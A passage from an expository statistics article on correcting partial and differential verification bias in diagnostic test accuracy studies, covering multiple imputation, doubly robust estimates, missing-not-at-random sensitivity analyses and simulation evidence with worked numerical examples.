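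Multiple imputation also fills in the missing disease status, but it gives each patient a definite yes or no, and it does so many times. Day and colleagues fit a logistic regression for disease to the verified patients and use it to calculate each unverified patient's probability of disease. They then classify each unverified patient as diseased or healthy by a random draw with that probability, and calculate sensitivity and specificity for all patients in the ordinary way. They repeat this with new random draws and average the results over all the rounds.

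Filling in the gaps once would treat guesses as if they were biopsy results, and the confidence interval would be too narrow. Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, use the disagreement between rounds to measure how much the guessing matters. If round m of M gives an estimate Q̂ₘ with variance Uₘ, then

Q̄ = (1/M) Σ Q̂ₘ

Ū = (1/M) Σ Uₘ

B = Σ (Q̂ₘ − Q̄)² / (M − 1)

total variance = Ū + (1 + 1/M)·B

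Ū is the uncertainty that would remain if everyone had been verified, B is the extra uncertainty from missing data, and the 1/M term accounts for the limited number of imputation rounds.

In Alonzo's 1,000 patients, disease status is missing for the 747 unverified negatives. Doctors found disease in 2 of the 83 negatives they verified, so each round should assign disease to about 18 of the 747. If the rate were exactly 2/83, random draws would vary that number by about 4 patients (one standard deviation). But a rate based on two diseased patients is very uncertain, which adds a variation of nearly 13 patients. Together they make the between-round variance, B, about 0.0112, while the average within-round variance, Ū, is only 0.0016. With many rounds, the 95% interval extends about 22 percentage points either side of 80%, as it does with the Begg–Greenes variance formula.

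To get this right, an analyst has to redraw the disease rate, or the regression coefficients, in each round. Rubin called such imputation "proper", and Harel and Zhou's procedure does this. Day and colleagues describe using the same fitted coefficients in all 100 rounds. Skipping the redraw in Alonzo's example would shrink the interval to about 10 points on either side, because it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

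Arifin and Yusof ran 85 rounds of imputation on their heart-scan data, roughly one for each percentage point of patients whose disease status was missing. This gave a sensitivity of 80.3%, with an interval of 67% to 94%, compared with 81.9% from Begg–Greenes. The difference comes from the patients with negative scans, 13.1% of whom had disease in the average completed dataset, compared with 11.4% in the Begg–Greenes calculation. Both figures are based on five patients, so the gap means little.

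### The dispute over Harel and Zhou's results

Harel and Zhou proposed multiple imputation for verification bias and claimed that it performs much better than Begg–Greenes. Their most striking evidence came from a study of diaphanography, a test for breast cancer that shines light through the breast. Of 900 women, 67 tested positive and 833 tested negative. Doctors verified 37 of the positives and found 26 cancers, and verified 51 of the negatives and found 7. The Begg–Greenes estimate of sensitivity was 28%, while five versions of multiple imputation gave 71% or 72%. Harel and Zhou concluded that Begg–Greenes badly underestimated the sensitivity.

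The sensitivity of 71% could not be right under the assumption that both methods share. About one in seven verified negatives had cancer, which implies 114 missed cancers among the 833 negatives. Even if all 30 unverified positives had cancer, the test would have caught only 56 cancers, for a sensitivity of 33%.

Hanley, Dendukuri and Begg contested the conclusion in a 2007 letter, and Harel and Zhou published a rejoinder. Begg had co-written the original 1983 correction for verification bias. Then de Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, found errors in the computations, as Alonzo recounts. Harel and Zhou (2008) acknowledged in *Correction* that their code had summed columns instead of rows. They had therefore reported the positive predictive value (26 of 37, or 70%) as the sensitivity and the negative predictive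 value (44 of 51, or 86%) as the specificity. With the code fixed, multiple imputation gave sensitivities of 29% to 30%, and Begg–Greenes gave 29%. The journal printed *Correction* before the paper by de Groot and colleagues, and *Correction* cited neither that paper nor the earlier letters. The editors apologised for the order of publication and the missing citations.

The working paper's other example, a liver scan, seems to contain the same mistake. Multiple imputation gave a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 67%, which are close to the predictive values among verified patients (88% and 67%). Begg–Greenes gave a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 74%. The published correction mentions only the breast cancer table.

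Harel and Zhou maintained that their conclusions still held because those conclusions rested on simulations. The simulations did show a weakness in the Begg–Greenes confidence intervals. In the hardest case, with 50 patients and a true sensitivity of 95%, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 33% of the time, compared with 93% for the best version of multiple imputation. Under the simulation's settings, about 67% of such samples would contain no verified patient whose disease the test had missed. The Begg–Greenes variance formula breaks down in those samples, so they account for essentially all of the intervals that missed the true value. Multiple imputation avoids this problem because its weak prior keeps the estimated disease rate among patients who test negative above zero. In the same case, the Begg–Greenes point estimate was closer to the true value on average, at 95.4%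 against 91.5% for multiple imputation.

In *Correcting for partial verification bias* (2011), de Groot and colleagues compared the methods again by deleting reference results from a complete study of 1,292 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. They found that either method worked when the reasons for the missing results were known, and recommended multiple imputation when the reasons were complex or unknown. This advice is sensible as a matter of convenience, because an imputation equation can include many recorded facts at once, but multiple imputation can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded.

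### Doubly robust estimates

Weighting fails if the verification equation is wrong, and imputation fails if the disease equation is wrong. A doubly robust estimate uses both equations and needs only one of them to be right. Write ρ̂ᵢ for patient i's predicted probability of disease. The method replaces each patient's disease status with

D̃ᵢ = VᵢDᵢ/π̂ᵢ − (Vᵢ − π̂ᵢ)ρ̂ᵢ/π̂ᵢ

and calculates

Se = Σ TᵢD̃ᵢ / Σ D̃ᵢ

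Sp = Σ (1 − Tᵢ)(1 − D̃ᵢ) / Σ (1 − D̃ᵢ)

For a test that returns a score, I(Tᵢ ≥ c) takes the place of Tᵢ. The formula for D̃ᵢ is easier to read after rearrangement:

D̃ᵢ = ρ̂ᵢ + Vᵢ(Dᵢ − ρ̂ᵢ)/π̂ᵢ

A doubly robust estimate starts with each patient's predicted probability of disease. For each verified patient, the researcher then adds the difference between the true result and the prediction (true result minus prediction), weighted up to also represent similar unverified patients.

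To see why one correct equation is enough, take patients who share the same test result and recorded facts. Let π and ρ be their true probabilities of verification and disease, and π\* and ρ\* the probabilities that the two equations assign. If data are missing at random, verification and disease are independent within this group, so the average of VᵢDᵢ is πρ. The average of D̃ᵢ is then

ρ\* + π(ρ − ρ\*)/π\*

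The correct answer is ρ. Subtracting it leaves

bias = (ρ\* − ρ)(π\* − π)/π\*

The bias is the product of the two equations' errors, divided by π\*. The first bracket is zero if the disease equation is right, and the second is zero if the verification equation is right. In either case, the sums for sensitivity and specificity are right on average, and the estimates approach the true values as the study grows.

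The stress echocardiography data can illustrate this, taking the Begg–Greenes result as correct. Suppose an analyst wrongly assumes every patient has a 20% chance of disease but uses the right weights. For the 80 positives, the assumption gives 16 diseased patients. Among the 50 verified, the analyst predicted 10 and angiography found 43, so the correction adds 33 × 1.6 = 52.8, for a total of 68.8. For the 407 negatives, the assumption gives 81.4 and the correction adds 9.4 × 14.54 = 136.6, for a total of 218.0. Both totals are the same as before, so sensitivity is again 24.0%.

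Now suppose the analyst has the right disease rates (86% for positives and 53.6% for negatives) but wrongly assumes that doctors verified each patient with probability one half. The predicted rates match the angiography results in both groups, so there is no error to weight and the sensitivity estimate is still 24.0%. With both mistakes together, the estimated totals are 82 diseased patients among the positives and 100.2 among the negatives, which gives a sensitivity of 45%.

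Alonzo reports that he and Pepe recommended the doubly robust estimate for practical use. It is a good default, but it can be less accurate than imputation alone if its equations for disease and verification are both wrong. Suppose the true disease probability in some group is 10% and the equation predicts 20%, while the true verification probability is 5% and the equation predicts 2%. Imputation would overestimate the disease by 10 percentage points. The true verification probability is 2.5 times the predicted one, so the doubly robust average is 20% + 2.5 × (10% − 20%) = −5%, which is 15 points too low. A negative percentage is obviously wrong, but less extreme errors produce figures that look reasonable.

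In *Nearest-Neighbor Estimation for ROC Analysis under Verification Bias*, Adimari and Chiogna (2015) used real data from 569 samples of breast masses, all with known diagnoses. The test was the size of the largest cell nuclei, and the covariate was a measure of the nuclei's shape. They then hid some of the diagnoses, keeping all of those where both measurements were above their medians, none where both were below, and each of the rest with a probability of 95%. A logistic regression cannot reproduce this pattern, so the verification equation was wrong. The samples with both measurements below their medians also had a verification probability of zero.

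At one cut-off, the full data gave a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 79%. Weighting gave 88% and 69%, and the doubly robust estimate gave 88% and 78%. Mean score imputation was within one percentage point of both full-data figures. Parts of the doubly robust curve were also impossible. A slight increase in the cut-off lowered its specificity from 82% to 78%, although a stricter cut-off can never clear fewer healthy patients. The same increase lowered its sensitivity by 11 points, although the full data contain only two malignant samples between those cut-offs. Most likely, the logistic regression had given one or both of them a very low verification probability and therefore a very large weight.

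Adimari and Chiogna found the doubly robust failure somewhat surprising, because the disease equation seemed to fit well. Judging by the bias formula, the reason may be that dividing a small error in the disease equation by a very small π\* makes it large. Their own alternative drops both regression equations and fills in each unverified patient's disease status from the one or three verified patients with the most similar measurements. Its estimates were close to those from the full data, but the proof that it works in large samples requires the average of 1/π to be finite, which rules out groups that are never verified. It succeeded here, as mean score imputation did, by extrapolating into a region with no verified samples. Adimari and Chiogna could confirm the extrapolation because they had hidden the diagnoses themselves, whereas researchers in an ordinary study don't have those diagnoses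 to check against.

### Errors that all of these methods share

The proof of double robustness used the missing-at-random assumption when it replaced the average of VᵢDᵢ with πρ. If doctors verify sicker patients for unrecorded reasons, that step is false, and getting one equation right no longer helps. If only one in ten of the unverified negatives in the stress echocardiography study had the disease, the true sensitivity would be about 57%, but Begg–Greenes, weighting and the doubly robust formula would all give 24%, and multiple imputation would give nearly the same. Agreement between the methods is therefore not evidence that the assumption holds. Alonzo advises researchers to record every factor that may affect whether a patient is offered and accepts the reference standard, and they can do this only while the study is running.

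The methods also assume that the reference standard is correct, so they multiply any mistakes it makes. In Alonzo's example, each verified patient with a negative test stands for ten patients. The test seemed to miss disease in two of these verified patients. If a pathologist had wrongly diagnosed disease in one of them, correcting that diagnosis would raise the estimated sensitivity from 80% to 89%.

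## When checking depends on the truth, or some cases are never checked

The corrections described so far all assume that the data are missing at random. When that assumption is in doubt, researchers can work out how much the answer depends on it, or replace it with another assumption that is usually just as hard to check.

### Why the data cannot test missing at random

In the stress echocardiography study, sensitivity is 24% if 203 of the 379 unverified patients with negative scans had the disease, as the Begg–Greenes correction implies, but about 57% if only 38 did. In the first case, doctors verified 6.9% of both the diseased and the healthy patients with negative scans. In the second, they verified 28% of the diseased patients and 3.7% of the healthy ones, perhaps because of how the patients described their pain. Both cases produce the same row of the table, with 15 diseased, 13 healthy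 and 379 unverified patients.

This happens because the table has only six counts, and only five of them are free to vary once the total is known. A full description of the study needs seven numbers: the prevalence, the sensitivity, the specificity, and a verification probability for each of the four combinations of test result and disease status. The missing-at-random assumption reduces the seven to five by making the verification probability the same for diseased and healthy patients with the same test result. The resulting model fits the table perfectly, but it would fit almost any other table as well, so the fit is no evidence that the assumption is true. A study ten times as large would have the same problem, because its table would still have only six counts.

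Doctors could settle the question by giving angiography to 30 of the 379 patients, chosen at random. They would expect to find disease in about 16 if the Begg–Greenes account is right and in about 3 if the other is. But the original reasons for not verifying these patients, such as the risk of an invasive procedure, would still apply.

### Zhou's verification ratios

Zhou (1993) extended the Begg–Greenes correction by adding the two missing numbers explicitly. Each is a ratio of verification probabilities for diseased and healthy patients with the same test result:

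k₁ = P(V = 1 | D = 1, T = 1) / P(V = 1 | D = 0, T = 1)

k₀ = P(V = 1 | D = 1, T = 0) / P(V = 1 | D = 0, T = 0)

If k₀ is 5, a diseased patient with a negative test is five times as likely to be verified as a healthy patient with a negative test. The odds of disease among verified negatives are then five times the odds among all negatives, so the correction divides them by five. In general, the estimated shares of diseased patients among all positives and all negatives become

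q₁ = s₁ / (s₁ + k₁r₁)

q₀ = s₀ / (s₀ + k₀r₀)

and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. When both ratios equal 1, these are the Begg–Greenes estimates. (Alonzo's review gives the condition as the two ratios being equal to each other, which isn't enough. If both were 2 in the stress echocardiography study, sensitivity would be 29%, not 24%.)

Here are the results for that study if k₁ stays at 1 and only k₀ varies:

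| k₀ | Share of all negatives with disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 20% | 92% |
| 1 (Begg–Greenes) | 54% | 24% | 94% |
| 2 | 37% | 32% | 96% |
| 5 | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 62% | 97% |

Specificity changes by about five percentage points across the table, while sensitivity triples. The table therefore gives a hospital a usable estimate of how often the scan wrongly flags healthy people. To estimate how many sick people the scan misses, the hospital would first have to judge how well its cardiologists spot them.

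Arifin and Yusof note that the ratios are usually unknown and difficult to estimate, so analysts use medical judgment to choose a range for them and report the lowest and highest resulting accuracy. Martinez and colleagues (2006) instead put probability distributions on the ratios. According to Alonzo, however, they base their prior distributions for sensitivity and specificity on the Begg–Greenes estimates. Those estimates assume that data are missing at random, so the priors pull the results towards what that assumption would give, even though the analysis was meant to avoid it.

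Rotnitzky and colleagues (2006) give a similar method for tests that return a score. The analyst specifies how much disease changes the log odds of going unverified, and the method places no restriction on how the recorded facts affect those odds. Given that choice, the data determine the AUC. Alonzo describes the assumption as untestable, but it is stated as a number that other researchers can see and change.

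Researchers who control the sampling can set the ratio themselves. Tang and colleagues review the charts of every patient an algorithm flags and of a random sample of the rest. Since a random draw can't depend on whether a patient has the disease, k₀ is 1 by design. The estimate can still be imprecise. In a breast cancer cohort of 2,503 patients whose charts they had read in full, the algorithm's true sensitivity for recurrence within three years was 63%. Repeated random samples of 125 unflagged charts gave estimates that averaged 66%, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 45% to 87%.

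They also simulated a small failure of the design, in which the odds of review in the second phase of sampling were 1.2 times as high for diseased patients as for healthy ones in the same risk group. The estimates of sensitivity and negative predictive value became too low, and their confidence intervals contained the true value less often. By Zhou's formula, if the disease is rare among patients who test negative and an analyst treats a ratio of 1.2 as 1, the estimated number of missed patients is about 20% too high, so a true sensitivity of 80% comes out at 77%. This error is much smaller than those in the table above, which come from doctors' choices made without a sampling plan.

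### The test ignorance region

An analyst who doesn't want to guess the ratios can find every pair of sensitivity and specificity that is consistent with the observed counts. Kosinski and Barnhart proposed this set, the test ignorance region, in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003). They argued that adjusting for data missing not at random involves "ultimately uncheckable assumptions", and that the usual sensitivity analysis explores only small changes around one fitted model.

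The calculation needs no statistics. Let a be the number of diseased patients among the unverified positives and b the number among the unverified negatives. In the stress echocardiography study, a can be anything from 0 to 30 and b anything from 0 to 379, and

Se = (43 + a) / (58 + a + b)

Sp = (392 − b) / (429 − a − b)

Sensitivity is lowest when all the unverified positives are healthy and all the unverified negatives are diseased, which gives 43 of 437, or 9.8%. It is highest in the opposite case, at 73 of 88, or 83.0%. Specificity ranges from 13 of 50, or 26.0%, to 392 of 399, or 98.2%. These limits cover only the uncertainty about the 409 unverified patients, not the sampling error in applying the results to other patients.

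The limits are too wide to establish that the scan is better than guessing. A sensitivity of 9.8% and a specificity of 26.0% can occur together, and a negative scan would then raise the probability of disease.

But the region is much smaller than a rectangle with those sides, because sensitivity and specificity are linked. A sensitivity of 74.1% requires a specificity above 91%, and a specificity of 65.0% requires a sensitivity below 16%. The naive pair, 74.1% and 65.0%, therefore lies outside the region, as Alonzo points out, even though each figure is possible separately. A test with the naive accuracy would flag 74.1% of diseased patients and 35.0% of healthy ones, so it would flag between 35.0% and 74.1% of patients in any mixture of the two. The scan flagged only 80 of 487, or 16.4%. This check requires no additional verified patients, and it rules out the naive estimates whatever the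 doctors' reasons were for ordering angiography.

Modest assumptions can shrink the region. An analyst might assume only that doctors were never more likely to verify a healthy patient than a diseased patient with the same scan result, so that both of Zhou's ratios are at least 1. The unverified patients in each row are then no more likely to be diseased than the verified ones, which limits a to at most 25.8 and b to at most 203. Specificity must then lie between 84% and 97%, which is a useful result, but sensitivity can still be anywhere from 16% to 82%.

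### Three answers from one heart-scan dataset

Instead of reporting a range, some researchers fit a model in which verification depends on disease and let the computer estimate how strongly. Arifin and Yusof do this with their heart-scan data, which come from SPECT, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer to show blood flow in the heart. Their tutorial gives three sets of estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

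| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 97.5% (95–100) | 14.4% (10–19) | 45.7% | 88.6% |
| Begg–Greenes | 81.9% (68–93) | 59.2% (55–62) | 45.7% | 88.6% |
| Model allowing missing not at random | 71.2% (62–80) | 64.4% (56–73) | 65.5% | 70.2% |

The naive pair is impossible here too, because it would require the scan to flag at least 85.6% of patients, but it flagged only 52.9%. The other two pairs are possible. The model in the last row makes the weakest assumption about verification and still has a narrower interval for sensitivity than Begg–Greenes, so its estimate might look like the best one. Its upper limit for sensitivity, 80.1%, is also below the Begg–Greenes estimate, which a reader could take as evidence against the missing-at-random assumption.

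The model comes from another 2003 paper by Kosinski and Barnhart and consists of three logistic regressions. Without covariates, the equation for disease has one parameter, the prevalence. The equation for the test result has two, which give the sensitivity and specificity. The equation for verification has three: a baseline, an effect of the test result and an effect of disease. The model therefore has six parameters, but the table has only five free cells, so at least one parameter must come from outside the data.

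A whole series of solutions therefore fits the table equally well. Write θ for the factor by which disease multiplies the odds of verification, which this model assumes to be the same for positive and negative scans. For any θ, the number of diseased patients among the u unverified patients in a row is s·u / (s + θr), and the resulting model reproduces all six counts exactly:

| θ | Unverified patients with disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
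|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.29 (the published estimate) | 50% | 71% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 76% | 63% |
| 1 (Begg–Greenes) | 27% | 82% | 59% |
| 2 | 17% | 86% | 56% |
| 5 | 8% | 91% | 53% |

The data give no reason to prefer one row of this table to another. So why did the software choose 0.29?

The software's answer appears to be the value it started from. The software uses the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which enters each unverified patient twice, once as diseased and once as healthy, with two weights that add up to one. It fits the three equations, uses them to update the weights, and repeats. The published predictive values imply 1,308.5 diseased patients. Angiography had found 200 of them, which leaves 1,108.5, exactly half of the 2,217 unverified patients. The algorithm would produce this number if it started with both weights at one half for every unverified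 patient. In a model of this form, each round changes how the diseased patients are divided between positive and negative scans but not their total, so the estimated share of unverified patients with disease stays at 50%.

If it had started from a guess of 20%, the same procedure would have ended at a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 57%. The starting guess also explains why the interval is narrow. If every bootstrap round starts from the same guess, the interval leaves out the uncertainty about that guess.

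The published solution is also medically odd. It implies that, among patients with positive scans, cardiologists sent 47% of the healthy ones to angiography but only 21% of the diseased ones. This is the reverse of what most people who write about verification bias assume, though it could happen if cardiologists skipped angiography whenever the disease seemed obvious.

### Whether more data can identify such a model

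Extra information about each patient can change the count of parameters. Alonzo notes that likelihood-based models of this kind need covariates or more than one diagnostic test. Suppose the analyst splits the heart-scan patients into two age groups and adds one age term to each of the three equations. The model then has nine parameters, and the two tables have ten free cells. The data may now determine a single solution, but only because the analyst has left out the interactions, for example by assuming that disease affects the odds of verification equally in old and young patients. Including all the interactions would give the model 14 parameters for the same ten free cells.

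Arifin and Yusof also ran the model with age included. Sensitivity was almost unchanged at 71.3%, but its interval widened to 51–89%, and the interval for the negative predictive value ran from 9% to 93%. The implied share of diseased patients among the unverified moved only from 50.0% to 50.2%. Either age provides very little information about the unverified patients, or the algorithm stopped before moving far from its starting point.

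Alonzo says that researchers can use such a model to test the missing-at-random assumption by checking whether the effect of disease on verification is zero. The test works only if the rest of the model is right, so it does not refute the argument that nobody can test the assumption. A significant result could mean that doctors responded to the disease itself, or that one of the omitted interactions is real.

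The same question arises for tests that return a score. Earlier work by Yu and colleagues (2018) relied on an instrumental variable, which in this setting usually means a recorded fact that is related to the disease but has no effect of its own on verification. Hu, Yu and Li (2024), in *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status*, prove that the model can be identified without one, under mild conditions. They use one logistic regression for disease among verified patients and another for verification, which includes disease as a predictor. Leaving out the covariates, their model implies that

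log odds of going unverified = ψ₁ + ψ₂x + log[1 − p(x) + e^β·p(x)]

where x is the score, p(x) is the probability of disease among verified patients with that score, and β measures how much disease itself affects verification. Everything in this equation except ψ₁, ψ₂ and β can be estimated from the data directly.

Very low and very high scores show how the data can determine β. If almost no verified patient with a very low score has the disease, p(x) is near zero and so is the last term. If almost every verified patient with a very high score has it, p(x) is near one and the last term is near β. A graph of the log odds against the score is therefore a straight line at low scores and a parallel line at high scores, shifted up or down by β, with a bend between them. The method estimates β from the bend. A yes-or-no test has only two possible scores, and two points always lie on a straight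 line, so there is no bend to measure.

The weakness is that a bend can have other causes. Suppose a clinic sends nearly everyone above a certain score for the definitive test, and the disease has no further influence on its decisions. The data are then missing at random, but the log odds of going unverified drop sharply at the cut-off, and in the fitted model this drop may appear as an effect of disease. Hu and colleagues propose checking the disease equation among verified patients and checking how well the whole model predicts who was verified. These checks can expose a badly fitting model, but they can't rule out one in which only the score matters and its effect is curved, because such a model can always fit the observed verification rates at least as well. *Estimation of the Volume Under the ROC Surface* (2016) makes a similar identifiability argument for diseases with three classes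 of patient, and also uses equations that are linear in the score.

### When a whole group goes unverified

When nobody in a group gets the reference standard, weighting fails because the verification probability is zero, and bounds and models have even less data to work with. *Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2x2 Diagnostic Tables* (Antonijevic, Sitalo and Vidakovic, 2026) discusses a 2002 study by Svirsky and colleagues of a computer-assisted brush biopsy for abnormal cells in the mouth. Of the 243 patients who had a scalpel biopsy after an abnormal result, 93 had precancerous changes or cancer, so the positive predictive value is 38%. Patients with normal results had no scalpel biopsy, and the published data don't include how many there were.

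Antonijevic and colleagues treat the 93 detected cases as a random draw from an unknown number of diseased patients, with the unknown sensitivity as the chance of detecting each one. But 93 cases could be 93% of 100 diseased patients or 10% of 930. Their Bayesian method therefore needs prior distributions for both unknowns, which it combines with the data to produce an estimate and an interval. They describe the two quantities as only weakly identified and recommend repeating the analysis with different priors. If an analyst starts with a strong belief that the test detects about 90% of cases, the estimate will mostly reflect that belief.

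Outside information about prevalence can be more useful if the number of patients with negative tests is known. Arifin and Yusof cite a method by Hajivandi and colleagues (2018) for studies that verify no negatives, which needs only a probability distribution for the prevalence. For example, suppose that doctors verified all 170 positives among Alonzo's 1,000 patients, found 80 with the disease, and verified no negatives. If other studies suggest a prevalence of 10%, there should be 100 diseased patients, so the sensitivity would be 80%. With a prevalence of 9% it would be 89%, and with 12% it would be 67%. Specificity would be 90% in all three cases, because a difference of 20 or 30 patients is small compared with the roughly 900 who are healthy.

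When a disease is known to be rare, researchers can estimate specificity quite well without verifying any negatives. But an outside figure for prevalence has to be very accurate to give a useful estimate of sensitivity, and it must apply to the patients in the study, who may be sicker than the general population.

### A weaker check for the remaining patients

Researchers often avoid gaps by giving hard-to-verify patients a different check, which De Groot and colleagues call differential verification. This often makes clinical sense, and it fills every cell of the table. But researchers may then treat two checks of different quality as if they were the same.

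Alonzo's numbers can show the effect. Suppose that all 170 positives have the reference standard, while doctors telephone the 830 negatives a few weeks later. If the telephone call detects half of the 20 diseased patients and raises no false alarms, the researchers count 10 missed patients instead of 20. Sensitivity comes out at 80 of 90, or 89%, and the negative predictive value rises from 97.6% to 98.8%. Specificity hardly changes. More generally, if the weaker check detects a share c of the patients whom the index test missed,

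measured sensitivity = Se / [Se + c(1 − Se)]

This is the formula for naive sensitivity under partial verification, with c in place of the ratio of the two verification rates, v₀/v₁. A follow-up that detects a tenth of the missed patients therefore inflates sensitivity as much as verifying a tenth of the negatives and ignoring the rest. But a reader can see 747 unverified patients in a table, whereas the diseased patients that a weak follow-up misses look healthy.

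The value of c may also be lower than the weaker check's reputation suggests. The check has to detect cases that the index test missed, and these may be mild cases that are hard for any inexpensive check to detect.

De Groot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a study of the elbow extension test, in which a doctor asks an injured patient to straighten the arm. A patient who can straighten it fully is supposed to be unlikely to have a fracture. The researchers planned X-rays for patients who tested positive. Patients who tested negative received a structured telephone call after 7 to 10 days and came back for an X-ray only if their answers met certain criteria. The researchers counted the rest of this group as having no clinically significant fracture, and reported one set of accuracy figures for the two checks combined.

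The study also happened to contain the data for a correction, because 181 patients with negative tests had X-rays against the protocol. De Groot and colleagues set aside the telephone results and used these 181 patients to represent all patients with negative tests, as in an ordinary correction for partial verification. The corrected negative predictive value for a fracture visible on X-ray was lower than the study had reported and below the desired 97%. This matters because the test is meant to let patients go home without an X-ray.

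The reanalysis also requires results to be missing at random. De Groot and colleagues state that they assume the decision to X-ray was random among patients with the same test result. But a doctor who breaks the protocol to order an X-ray may well have a reason, such as swelling or a particularly painful spot. The 181 patients would then have been more likely to have fractures than the other patients who tested negative, and the corrected predictive value would be too low. The figure based on the telephone results is probably too high, so the true predictive value for fractures visible on X-ray may lie between the two.

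*Adjusting for differential-verification bias in diagnostic-accuracy studies* (2011) applies a Bayesian model to the same elbow data. The model treats X-ray and follow-up as separate, imperfect measures of whether the elbow is fractured. It estimates the test's accuracy against the true fracture status as well as against each check. This avoids treating X-rays as infallible, but nobody observes the true status directly, so the results depend partly on prior assumptions about how often each check is wrong.

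*Evaluating diagnostic accuracy in the face of multiple reference standards* (2013) warns that differential verification can severely bias estimates, that some forms are riskier than others, and that judging the risk requires detailed information about which patients received which check.

The two checks may also measure different things. For appendicitis, de Groot and colleagues note that a microscope can reveal even a few inflamed cells in a removed appendix, while follow-up shows whether the patient recovers without surgery. Follow-up labels more patients as healthy, and some of those labels may be right for the surgeon's decision. A healthy label may also be right for a patient whose small elbow fracture heals without treatment. De Groot and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard, so doctors can choose the figure that matches their decision.

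## Simulations of how well the corrections work

In a simulation, researchers generate artificial patients whose disease status they know, hide that status for some of them, and compare the corrected estimates with the truth. Repeating this many times shows how far off the estimates are on average, how much they vary between simulated studies, and how often a 95% interval contains the true value. A simulation cannot show whether real doctors choose patients for verification in the same way, because the researchers write the selection rule. In most of the simulations below, that rule depends only on the test result, so the data are missing at random.

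The corrections work well when the sample is large and checking is only mildly selective. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) simulated doctors who verified 80% of positives and 40% of negatives. They generated 500 data sets for each of 12 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, with either 200 or 1,000 patients. In one combination with 1,000 patients, the prevalence was 10%, the true sensitivity 60% and the true specificity 90%. The naive estimates averaged 75% for sensitivity and 82% for specificity. Begg–Greenes and inverse-probability weighting both averaged 60% and 90%, and multiple imputation was within a percentage point of them. Real checking can be far more selective. In the stress echocardiography study, doctors verified positives at nine times the rate of negatives, compared with twice the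 rate in these simulations.

### Too few false negatives

A false negative is a diseased patient whom the test missed. Cronin and Vickers showed how much a corrected estimate can depend on a handful of them. In their invented screening study, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. The other 400 have a normal scan, and 40 of them have a biopsy. Each cancer among those 40 stands for ten among the 400:

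| False negatives among 40 biopsies | Estimated missed cancers among 400 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Differences of this size arise easily by chance. If 5 of 40 biopsies find cancer, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 4% to 27%. Cronin and Vickers convert this range to a sensitivity of roughly 40% to 75%, and the correction formula gives a slightly wider range, 38% to 80%.

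They then simulated a larger study with a test that returns a score. It had 5,000 patients, a prevalence of 10% and a true AUC of 0.750. The chance of verification rose with the score, and they adjusted it so that 10%, 30% or 60% of patients had the reference standard. In two further versions they changed which patients the simulated doctors checked. They ran each version 2,000 times:

| Share verified | Which patients | Mean corrected AUC | Middle 95% of estimates | Intervals containing the truth |
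|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 0.750 | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| 60% | More at high scores | 0.750 | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 30% | More at high scores | 0.752 | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
| 10% | More at high scores | 0.758 | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 10% | Nearly even across scores | 0.751 | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost nobody in the lowest three tenths | 0.728 | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

With 10% of patients verified, mostly at high scores, the average corrected AUC is close to the true value, so the correction removes the bias. But the estimates vary so much that a single study could produce an AUC of 0.58, which is not much better than guessing, or 0.86, which would be a good test. Cronin and Vickers note that a fully verified study of 100 patients would have about the same precision, so partial verification reduces precision about as much as losing 98% of the patients would.

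The last two rows show that more checks do not always give more precise estimates. Verifying 500 patients spread almost evenly across the scores gave estimates about half as variable as verifying 3,000 patients, almost none of whom had the lowest scores. The estimates from the 3,000 patients were also biased, because the simulated doctors gave the lowest scorers practically no chance of verification.

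The estimates vary so much in the simulation because doctors verify very few patients with low scores. When doctors verify 10% of patients and favour those with high scores, someone in the lowest-scoring tenth has a 0.6% chance of verification, so doctors verify about 3 of these 500 people. Only about 6 of the 500 have the disease, so usually none of the 3 does, and the corrected AUC is then slightly too high, at about 0.76 on average. But if one of the 3 has the disease, the correction treats a third of the group, or 167 people, as having it, and the AUC falls to about 0.57.

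It therefore matters where the false negatives are as well as how many there are. In five example runs, Cronin and Vickers counted the false negatives among patients with below-median scores. Two runs had two each, but their corrected AUCs were 0.690 and 0.550. The run with the most false negatives, four, had the highest AUC, 0.852. Alonzo and Pepe's doubly robust semiparametric method gave almost the same results for the five runs, from 0.546 to 0.857. Double robustness protects against a wrong equation, but not against having only three verified patients at the bottom of the scale.

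The corrections are more accurate for better tests. Five corrected estimates ranged from 0.827 to 0.920 when the true AUC was 0.9, and from 0.284 to 0.754 when it was 0.6.

Cronin and Vickers found that bootstrap confidence intervals were too narrow to warn readers of the uncertainty, because bootstrapping can only reuse the false negatives that the study happened to find, at the scores where it found them. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) reports more encouraging simulations, in which intervals based on multiple imputation worked reasonably well for true AUCs of 0.8 to 0.95 and greatly outperformed naive ones. Those simulations also assumed that data were missing at random.

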